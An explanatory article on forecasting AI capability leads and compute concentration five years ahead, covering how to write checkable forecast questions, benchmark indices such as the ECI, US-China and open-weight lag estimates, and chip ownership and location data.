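# Forecasting AI races and compute concentration five years ahead, and scoring the forecasts

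## What a five-year AI forecast claims and how it can be checked

Forecasts of the AI race predict which companies and countries will have the most capable AI systems some years from now, and who will hold the specialised chips those systems run on. A *capability lead* is how far one developer or country is ahead of another in what its systems can do, measured in months, index points or rank. *Compute concentration* is how much of the world's AI computing power ("compute") a few companies or countries own or use. Governments write export rules and companies build data centres partly based on beliefs about both, so it matters whether the forecasts are accurate.

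A checkable forecast needs a quantity, a date, a source that settles the matter, and a probability distribution over the possible values. Suppose the question is what share of the world's AI computing power Chinese companies will own at the end of 2031. If one person answers "China will still be far behind" and another answers "China will have caught up", they could still disagree in 2032 about who was right, because neither answer gives a specific share or names a source for measuring it.

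### Making the question checkable

AI chips differ so much in speed that counting them would mislead. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which converts any chip into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing speed. *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures theoretical peak speed and ignores memory, software and the links between chips. Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates the computing power of chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's.

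The question also needs to define "own". Epoch credits a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so computing power that a Chinese firm rents abroad does not count as Chinese. Epoch also leaves out chips smuggled into China. By these rules, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Based on customs records, about 10% of chips have ended up in China since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A question about China's share therefore has two possible answers unless it names its source.

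The date in a forecast can be ambiguous. Epoch mostly counts chips when the seller books the revenue, but the buyer may be a firm that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data centre. Epoch may also revise its estimates, so a careful question writer would specify when the estimate will be read, such as "the figure for the fourth quarter of 2031, as it stands on 30 June 2032". They would also name a substitute source in case the database has closed by then.

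Forecasters call this last step *resolution*, which means using a stated rule and source to decide what the outcome was. A forecast's *horizon* is the time between making it and learning the outcome, here a little over five years.

Epoch's figures are estimates based on company disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. Epoch publishes a median with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For Google's own chips, that range was 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. The Chinese figures are even less certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), working with Epoch's data on AI computing clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. Because these figures are estimates, anyone who answers the 2031 question is predicting what Epoch will publish. That is close to predicting the truth, but a forecaster who expects Epoch to undercount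 China should answer lower than he believes the true figure to be.

A forecast also includes a probability distribution over possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a median of 6% and a 90% chance that the share will lie between 2% and 15%. An outcome of 5% would fall well within that range, while 25% would count heavily against the forecast. A forecast of only "6%" will almost certainly be off by some amount, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the forecaster was overconfident or just unlucky. Scoring formulas turn the distribution and the outcome into a number that can be used to rank forecasters.

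Other questions use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that all the chips actually perform over an AI model's whole training run. It relates to H100e roughly as distance relates to speed. One H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, or 1.7 × 10²⁰ in a day at full speed. Capability is harder to measure, so most forecasters use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test problems with a rule for marking the answers.

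### Forecasts, scenarios, conditions and targets

Much of what is called forecasting in this field would fail the test above, though some of it was not intended to meet that test. Huawei is a good example because people make several kinds of statements about its future.

Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e, against 23 million H100e for Nvidia. That puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's output, and at 6% even at the edges of Epoch's confidence intervals. This forecast has a horizon of months, and its error can be measured once the production figures are in.

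Huawei's roadmap sets a target of doubling chip performance in each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Anyone will be able to check whether Huawei meets this target, but the company gave no probability of doing so, and it has reasons to publish an ambitious plan whether or not its engineers expect to meet it. Scoring the roadmap as if Huawei had claimed certainty would be unfair and teach little. Someone else could make a forecast from it by giving, say, a 60% chance that the Ascend 970 ships by the end of 2028.

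Epoch also makes a *conditional forecast* that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor). This forecast can be scored only if the condition holds. The condition has already failed for 2026 on Epoch's own numbers, which include 430,000 chips built with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and another 80,000 built with newly smuggled memory. If Huawei also uses foreign memory in 2028, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

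A *scenario* is a description of how things might go. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and AI systems in 2030 range from tools that need constant human support to the equals of human remote workers. The OECD judged all four plausible and gave no probabilities. Something close to one of them is bound to happen, so events cannot prove the set wrong. *AI 2027*, a story of rapid progress, is also a scenario, but it is detailed enough for readers to compare it with events. The Safety Report also contains a forecast. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 7.4% for the share of US electricity that AI will use by the end of 2030, which can be scored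 if there is an agreed source for the electricity figures.

Scenarios can still be useful. A defence ministry prepares for an invasion it thinks unlikely, without waiting for analysts to agree on the odds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the US research organisation RAND, recommends that planners use AI forecasts in this way, as prompts for preparation. But an institution that uses forecasts only as scenarios never finds out whose forecasts deserve belief.

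### Who wants the forecasts, and how people make them

Forecasts can give governments time to prepare. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that if roughly human-level AI could plausibly arrive within two decades, investment, institutional reform and foreign policy have to reflect that now. By their count, Europe has only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and such infrastructure is slow to build. Forecasts have a more immediate use in decisions about export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against loosening the controls by forecasting that if the United States exports three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China will gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

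Companies face similar delays. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a laboratory planning its computing supply for 2031 already depends on decisions that chipmakers are making today. Researchers, by contrast, make quantitative forecasts to spell out assumptions that would otherwise stay vague, so that others can challenge them one at a time.

Sarma and colleagues observe that officials have tended to underuse forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help them judge whether their own choices would change it. They recommend asking more conditional questions, such as what would happen under a particular export policy or level of investment. This is sensible, but it makes the forecasts harder to check. Once a government picks one policy, forecasts about the policies it rejected can't be scored,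 so forecasters build a track record most slowly on the questions officials most want answered.

The RAND review is the broadest recent survey of how people make such forecasts. It covers forecasts of the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and explicitly excludes countries' relative capabilities. It is not a systematic review, and language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction. However, forecasters use the methods it covers to predict leads in AI and compute.

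Expert surveys are the oldest of them. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. They gave a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two events sound nearly the same, but their medians are 69 years apart, which is a strong reason to word forecast questions exactly.

Crowd platforms and prediction markets pool many people's judgements and reward accuracy. They draw on a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Systematic scoring in the tournament showed that some people, now called *superforecasters*, beat simple baselines by a wide margin. On Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, the community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

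Compute-centric models base their forecasts on hardware. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, estimates how much training compute human-level AI would need by analogy with the brain and evolution, then projects when a developer could afford that much. The model's median date was around 2050, and Cotra's own median two years later was around 2040. Modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the projected date by decades.

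The simplest method is to extrapolate a trend. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and the forecaster assumes it will keep growing at that rate. This works until the trend breaks, and the forecaster can't tell from the trend alone when that will happen.

The review finds that AI timeline forecasts lack validation. AGI has not arrived, so no forecast of its date has resolved. An older analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce them. Benchmarks become less useful over time. Skill at forecasting short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term ones. As evidence for this last concern, the review cites a tournament on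 existential risk in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially after months of structured argument. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the disagreement shows only that at least one group is wrong, not which one. The concern is still reasonable, because hardly anyone has data that would dispel it.

Forecasts of leads and compute avoid the worst of these problems. A share of the world's chips has a value every quarter, so forecasts of it resolve. Sarma and colleagues also rate trends in compute and capital investment as robust signals and specific AGI dates as weak ones, though they are rating a signal's consistency and independence, not its predictive accuracy. They want forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would produce scores quickly but wouldn't show whether someone who forecasts well 18 months ahead also does so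 60 months ahead.

### Why five years is a hard horizon

A small error in a growth rate becomes a large error in a five-year forecast. If a quantity starts at X and grows by a factor g each year, after five years it is X × g⁵. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Five years at that pace multiplies it by 98, compared with 32 at 2-fold growth and 243 at 3-fold. If the true rate were 2.5-fold, a forecaster who assumed 2-fold or 3-fold would be off by a fifth after one year and by a factor of two and a half or three after five. A wrong growth rate repeats the same error every year, so the spread of errors (on a logarithmic scale) is five times as wide after five years as after one. If the errors were independent from year to year, they would partly cancel, and the spread would grow only with the square root of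 time, to about 2.2 times its one-year size.

Shares of compute are easier to forecast than totals, because an error common to every country cancels out. But errors in relative growth rates still compound. Say China starts with 5% of the world's compute, and the rest of the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year. After one year, China's share would be 4% if its stock grew 2-fold a year and 6% if it grew 3-fold, a difference well within the noise of the estimates. After five years, its share would be 1.7% or 11.6%.

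The range is even wider for capability. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. Bengio and colleagues put the gain at about threefold a year for language models, but note that the evidence is consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. If sustained for five years, those two rates would compound to 32-fold and nearly 7,800-fold. A forecaster could predict every chip shipment correctly and still have little idea what a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips will be able to do with them.

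The measures used in a forecast can also change before it is scored. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. Someone who had forecast the leader's margin on MMLU five years ahead would have learned mainly where the test's ceiling was. Hardware units also become outdated. The H100e is based on 8-bit speed, but Epoch already compares Huawei's and Nvidia's newest chips at 4-bit. Ownership can change as well. The AI developer xAI owned most of the computing power it used until SpaceX bought the company, so anyone scoring an older question about xAI's share must now decide what to count.

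Five years is also long enough for people to react, sometimes to the forecasts themselves. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep. Government policy can also disrupt a trend, and can do so more quickly. After the US tightened controls on one Nvidia chip, official exports to China paused, and within a year Huawei had become the country's largest source of AI computing power by rated speed. A forecaster who extends a trend for five years is also predicting how US and Chinese officials will respond to it.

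Finally, there are very few resolved forecasts to learn from. The well-known forecasts of 2020, such as Cotra's and the early Metaculus medians, mostly concern an event that has not happened. Several measures that would suit a five-year question are less than five years old. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced its *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate. This is unrelated to the horizon of a forecast. Epoch opened its database of chip owners in April 2026, so the first five-year forecasts of its figures cannot resolve before 2031.

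## Measuring who leads in AI capability

To measure a capability lead, an analyst needs a scale that covers every model and a rule for converting scores into a gap. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model was between one and six months behind the best American models, depending on the scale and the rule.

### Putting every model on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that each model *m* has a single capability C_m, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

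score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise as capability passes that point.

The curve also shows that a benchmark barely separates the best models once it is *saturated*, meaning that they all score close to full marks. With a slope of 1, a model at the benchmark's difficulty scores 50% and a model one unit better scores 73%. Models four and five units above the difficulty are also one unit apart in capability, but they score 98.2% and 99.3%.

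Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the actual scores. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were scored on both of their benchmarks. To keep enough overlap, the researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

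The equation alone does not fix the scale, because predicted scores stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes halved. Two values therefore have to be chosen. The paper gives WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. In its public index, the ECI, Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at exactly 150. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperatures in Celsius, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Using the two models' scores to convert between the paper's scale and the ECI shows that the leading models have improved by about 13 ECI points a year, or slightly more than one a month.

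Some of the uncertainty comes from limited data. Hardly any model does well on the newest benchmarks, so scores on them lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overstates how hard those benchmarks are. Epoch ran some of the tests itself but took other scores from outside sources, which used different prompts and supporting software. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. A single number also doesn't show specialisation. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite.

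The uncertainty in capability scores is large compared with the leads people want to measure. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to about ten months of progress at the frontier. The gap between two models' scores is less uncertain than it appears from their separate intervals, because some errors affect both scores.

Scores also change after publication, since every new result changes the whole fit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3 in Epoch's table from around the end of 2025, but only 0.8 points below it in the May 2026 table. Epoch's rule for the US-China gap treats models within one point as equal, so DeepSeek-V3.2 went from trailing o3 to matching it, although neither model had changed. If GPT-5 was the next clearly better American model, this revision cut China's estimated lag on the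 day DeepSeek-V3.2 came out from seven and a half months to about four.

### Turning two curves into a lag

Suppose two countries each release a new best model every four months, with these scores:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | January: 139 | May: 145 | September: 149 | January: 151 |
| Country B | February: 134 | June: 137 | October: 138 | February: 147 |

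When B releases its fourth model, its lag behind A is five months if measured from A's nearest better model, released in September, and nine months if measured from A's nearest worse model, released in May. If an analyst instead assumes that A improved steadily between May and September, A would have reached B's score of 147 in July, which gives a lag of seven months.

The remaining method fits a straight line to each country's scores and measures the horizontal distance between the lines. Both lines here rise by one point a month. B's new model is two points above B's line, which is at 145 in February. A's line passed 145 in June, so the lag is eight months. Fitted lines depend less on the timing of any one release, but they treat a sudden jump as noise. If B's jump lasts, eight months overstates the lag.

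The blogger scaling01 (2026) applied all of these methods to Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, first with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and then with the ECI. The ECI score was preliminary, based on the few results available in the model's first days.

| Method | Example above | Kimi K3, ECI | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
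| Nearest better model | 5 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |
| Steady progress between models | 7 months | 5.3 months | 1.5 months |
| Nearest worse model | 9 months | 5.3 months | 1.6 months |
| Fitted lines | 8 months | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |

Kimi K3's measured standing depends more on the choice of index than on the method. By scaling01's count, tests of AI agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and its fixed weights don't reflect how hard each test is. In scaling01's view, the index measures everyday usefulness more than general capability.

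These lags all measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, and it can be much longer. Based on the ECI trend, scaling01 expected Chinese models to need 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected users in April 2026.

### The US-China gap in 2026

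Epoch AI estimated that China lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and found the last date when the leading American model was no better. This nearest-better-model rule gives the shortest lag in the example above, and the one-point allowance for ties shortens it further. The 14-month lag runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. Because the three-year average includes this early gap, it may be a poor guide to the current one.

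The US government's own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing results and included two that are not public, which makes its comparison harder to game. CAISI's statistical model resembles the ECI's but uses results on individual questions, and it gives equal weight to five subject areas.

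The CAISI results also show how much the lead depends on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on CAISI's private software test DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An index made mostly of contest mathematics would have shown almost no gap.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's chart shows the gap between US and Chinese models widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady. The evidence for widening looks weak, because CAISI's next major test suggested the gap was narrowing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of about six months. But the tests had changed. The July results leave out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5.

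Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "largely closed", according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). According to an AI-generated digest on the same page, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on a leaderboard in March and led the best Chinese model by 2.7%, or about 40 points. That percentage means very little, because the zero point of such ratings is usually arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce the lead to 1.6% without changing the gap in points. If the ratings follow the usual Elo convention, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, a 40-point lead means winning about 56% of direct comparisons. That is a small advantage, but converting it into months requires knowing when an American model first reached the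 Chinese model's rating.

The three figures are largely compatible because they measure different things. Epoch averaged three years of mostly public benchmarks, CAISI tested one model partly on private benchmarks, and Stanford reported a difference in ratings as a percentage. For a question about general capability, CAISI's method protects best against developers training for the test, but it covers few models and comes from a government with a stake in the race.

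A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as a four-month-old American model. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 did so in any.

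### Open-weight models

Analysts often also measure the capability gap between closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. This gap overlaps with the one between American and Chinese models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months and about seven ECI points from 2023 to October 2025, and by four months and eight points from January to May 2026. The four-month figure uses a generous rule that counts an open model as caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag rises to six months. Epoch also compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.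 The estimated lag for early 2026 is therefore four, six or about eight months, depending on how it is measured.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch says its own figure may be too low for the same reason, and because leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

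Most later estimates are shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in summer 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In September, Mozilla used METR's time horizons to estimate a gap of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy.

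HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary from December 2026, reports the newest figures, which come from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Raschka uses one frozen version of an Artificial Analysis index because the tests in the main index change too often for long comparisons. Most major open models were two to six months behind proprietary models when they came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind at release, but by 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The answer to a question about the lag on a single date therefore depends heavily on who released a model that month.

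### What the public data can support

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but concluded that the data could not support forecasts without strong extra assumptions. He instead audited 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, using evidence up to 12 August 2026. Because he chose which systems to include, the audit's percentages describe his sample, not the whole field.

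Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models increasingly keep their compute secret, and the sample has no estimate for any closed model released in 2026. None of the open-weight systems has a METR time horizon in Costa's data, which also makes it hard to tell which open models Mozilla used. Anyone predicting a lead in 2031 from each country's computing power would therefore have to estimate the link between compute and time horizon from seven closed systems released close together in time, then assume that it also holds for the open-weight models that China mostly builds.

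The second finding is that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%) come from METR's time horizon programme. Costa does not criticise METR for this, but the results come from one team using one set of tasks, so they are not independent. If METR's tasks favour one kind of model, most of the evidence shares that bias, and a forecast range that treats the results as independent will be too narrow.

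The third finding is that revising a benchmark can change its scale. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its test. On a logarithmic scale, a difference of one unit in the old version became 1.206 units in the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Suppose forecasters are predicting whether the leader's time horizon will be at least four times the follower's. A ratio of 3.5 on the old version would become about 4.5 on the new one, so the answer would change from no to yes for the same two systems. Seven systems are too few to estimate the change in scale precisely, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 31.

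A lag in months is less sensitive to revisions of the scale than a ratio or a gap in points. If a revision stretches the scale but leaves the models in the same order, the nearest better model and its release date stay the same, though lags calculated from fitted lines can still change.

### Writing a question that outlasts its benchmark

Here is a race question that could still be resolved in 2032:

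> Averaged over every day of the fourth quarter of 2031, how many months earlier did a US developer publicly release a model with a higher ECI score than the best publicly released Chinese model? The question uses scores as of 30 June 2032.

The first such American release sets the lag, and the figure is negative if China leads. The question also needs some rules:

- Count the lag from the order of the models, with no allowance for ties, and average it over at least a quarter so that one release cannot decide the outcome.
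- Define a model's country by its developer's headquarters. Say whether models open only to selected users count, since Mythos Preview would have been a borderline case.
- Name the version of the index as well as the reading date, and save a copy of the scores when the question opens.
- If the question uses a single benchmark, name a harder successor in advance and a trigger for switching, such as both countries' best models scoring above 90%.
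- Accept a replacement index only if it has scored enough of the same models as the old one. They should come from both countries and cover weak models as well as strong ones. About 30 would be a sensible minimum on Costa's figures.
- Name a second source from a different organisation, preferably one with private tests, and ask the same question about it from the start. If the first source closes, forecasters will already have given a separate forecast for the second, and nobody will have to convert one index into the other.

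## Measuring how concentrated computing power is

A company can use AI chips it doesn't own, and a country can host chips that foreigners own and use. Who "has" the world's computing power therefore depends on whether chips are counted by owner, location or user. For example, Oracle, an American cloud company, has a site in Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. A chip there counts as American by owner, Indonesian by location and probably Chinese by user.

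### From chip sales to owners

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold and then how many went to each buyer. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power and go to the widest range of customers.

Epoch first estimates how many chips Nvidia sold from its revenue and average chip prices, then estimates Microsoft's share. Analysts at Bloomberg put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's revenue, and chip counts from the research firm Omdia imply 18%. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, so the average of the two estimates corresponds to 21% of data-centre revenue. Microsoft probably pays less per chip than smaller customers. If large buyers account for a fraction *h* of sales and get a discount *d*, they get (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips for their money as the average price would suggest. With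 *h* at one half and a discount of 5% to 10%, that is 3% to 6% more chips.

Epoch then checks its estimates against two other kinds of evidence. The first is Nvidia's repeated statement that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, which limits the total of the separate estimates. The second is companies' published capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was presumably driving that spending up. Epoch therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible, but it is a judgement, and most of the 2025 shares still rest on analysts' figures from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025.

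Epoch uses different methods for other owners. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's chips to Amazon, and Huawei's to Chinese companies as a group. For CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, it converts disclosed electrical capacity into about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation. If the chips already running rented for $2 to $3 an hour and were busy 80% of the time, they would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

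Crediting all TPUs to Google worked through 2025 but is unlikely to work in 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own directly. Epoch expects about 600,000 of them in 2026, which at 2.3 H100e each is about 1.4 million H100e. Anyone using that rule to resolve a question about Google's share would count Anthropic's chips as Google's.

Epoch gets its 90% ranges by running its models thousands of times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. The range for CoreWeave is 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. One uncertain input, Meta's share of AMD's main AI chips in 2025, runs from 30% to 60% because it is based on one firm's figure for 2024.

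Epoch AI warns that overlapping ranges can make a ranking look more doubtful than it is. If Nvidia has sold between 10 and 14 million H100e, and company A bought 12% of them and company B 10%, then A owns 1.2 to 1.7 million and B owns 1.0 to 1.4 million. The ranges overlap, but A owns more than B whatever the total is.

### Owners and users

At the end of 2025, the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100e, roughly 25% of the world total, mostly in TPUs.

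The size of the rise is less certain than the direction. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the sales data starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. Leaving out Amazon's early chips makes the 63% too low, while leaving out Huawei's makes it too high. Epoch AI has also published different figures for the same finding, and a newsletter note gave the five companies about two-thirds, up from about 60%. A question asking whether they owned at least 70% would resolve as yes or no depending on which page was used.

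The companies that train leading models are mostly absent from the list of owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to large owners but get only part of their parents' chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer used for research, training and running its models in December 2025. The last column shows each median estimate as a share of the 20 million H100e that chip designers had sold by then.

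| Developer | Median, million H100e | 90% range | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3% |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company has disclosed its electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, faster than its power supply, because newer chips do more work per watt. DeepMind's figure depends on how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other products, which Google doesn't publish. Epoch's median estimate for DeepMind equals about a third of Google's chips, with a range from a fifth to a half. OpenAI probably used slightly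 more computing power than DeepMind, but this is far from certain.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 31% of the chips sold. But chips take time to install. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch newsletter article from May 2026, assumes a delay of one quarter and estimates that 16 million H100e are running, which would raise the five developers' share to 38%. On either figure, ownership is much more concentrated than use by leading developers. The largest owner has about 25% of the world's computing power, while the largest of these developers uses about 9% to 11%.

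### Where the chips are

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China 10%, according to the customs-based database that Epoch AI launched in October 2026 and updated on 12 November. China's share includes the chips it made itself. The US share of new computing power was between 60% and 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's data. China received 18% of the chips, but they were slower on average.

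Customs records can also reveal chips that never appear in company accounts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with smuggling.

Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of individual sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of computing equipment in August 2026, according to Epoch's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how the researchers measured the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove and used that to estimate the site's electrical power. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were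 inside.

Epoch estimates that the data centre Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, gets 864 H100e from each megawatt. At that rate Horinger would have about 147,000 H100e, nearly twice the actual estimate. Estimates based on electricity will therefore overstate China's computing power unless they allow for its less efficient chips. The 7% is also a poor measure of the gap between the countries, since China has received about a seventh as much computing power as the United States.

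### Why China has 5% in one dataset and 15% in another

In May 2025, China had 15% of the world's *GPU cluster* performance and the United States had about three-quarters, according to Epoch AI. A GPU cluster is a large group of AI chips that work together. Seven months later, Chinese companies had just over 5% in Epoch's ownership data.

Timing explains only part of the difference. If the world's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have grown 1.7-fold in those seven months. Even if China had added no chips, its share would have fallen only from 15% to about 9%.

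Uneven coverage probably explains much of the rest. The cluster dataset lists individual sites and covers only about 10% to 20% of global cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that compares the two countries. The ownership data starts from total chip sales. If researchers find a larger fraction of China's clusters than of everyone else's, the cluster dataset will overstate China's share. For example, if China's true share were 6%, a dataset that included 40% of Chinese computing power and 14.5% of the rest would show 15%. That dataset would still miss most of China's computing power, so this explanation is compatible with the view of Federal Reserve staff that the Chinese cluster figures are a lower bound.

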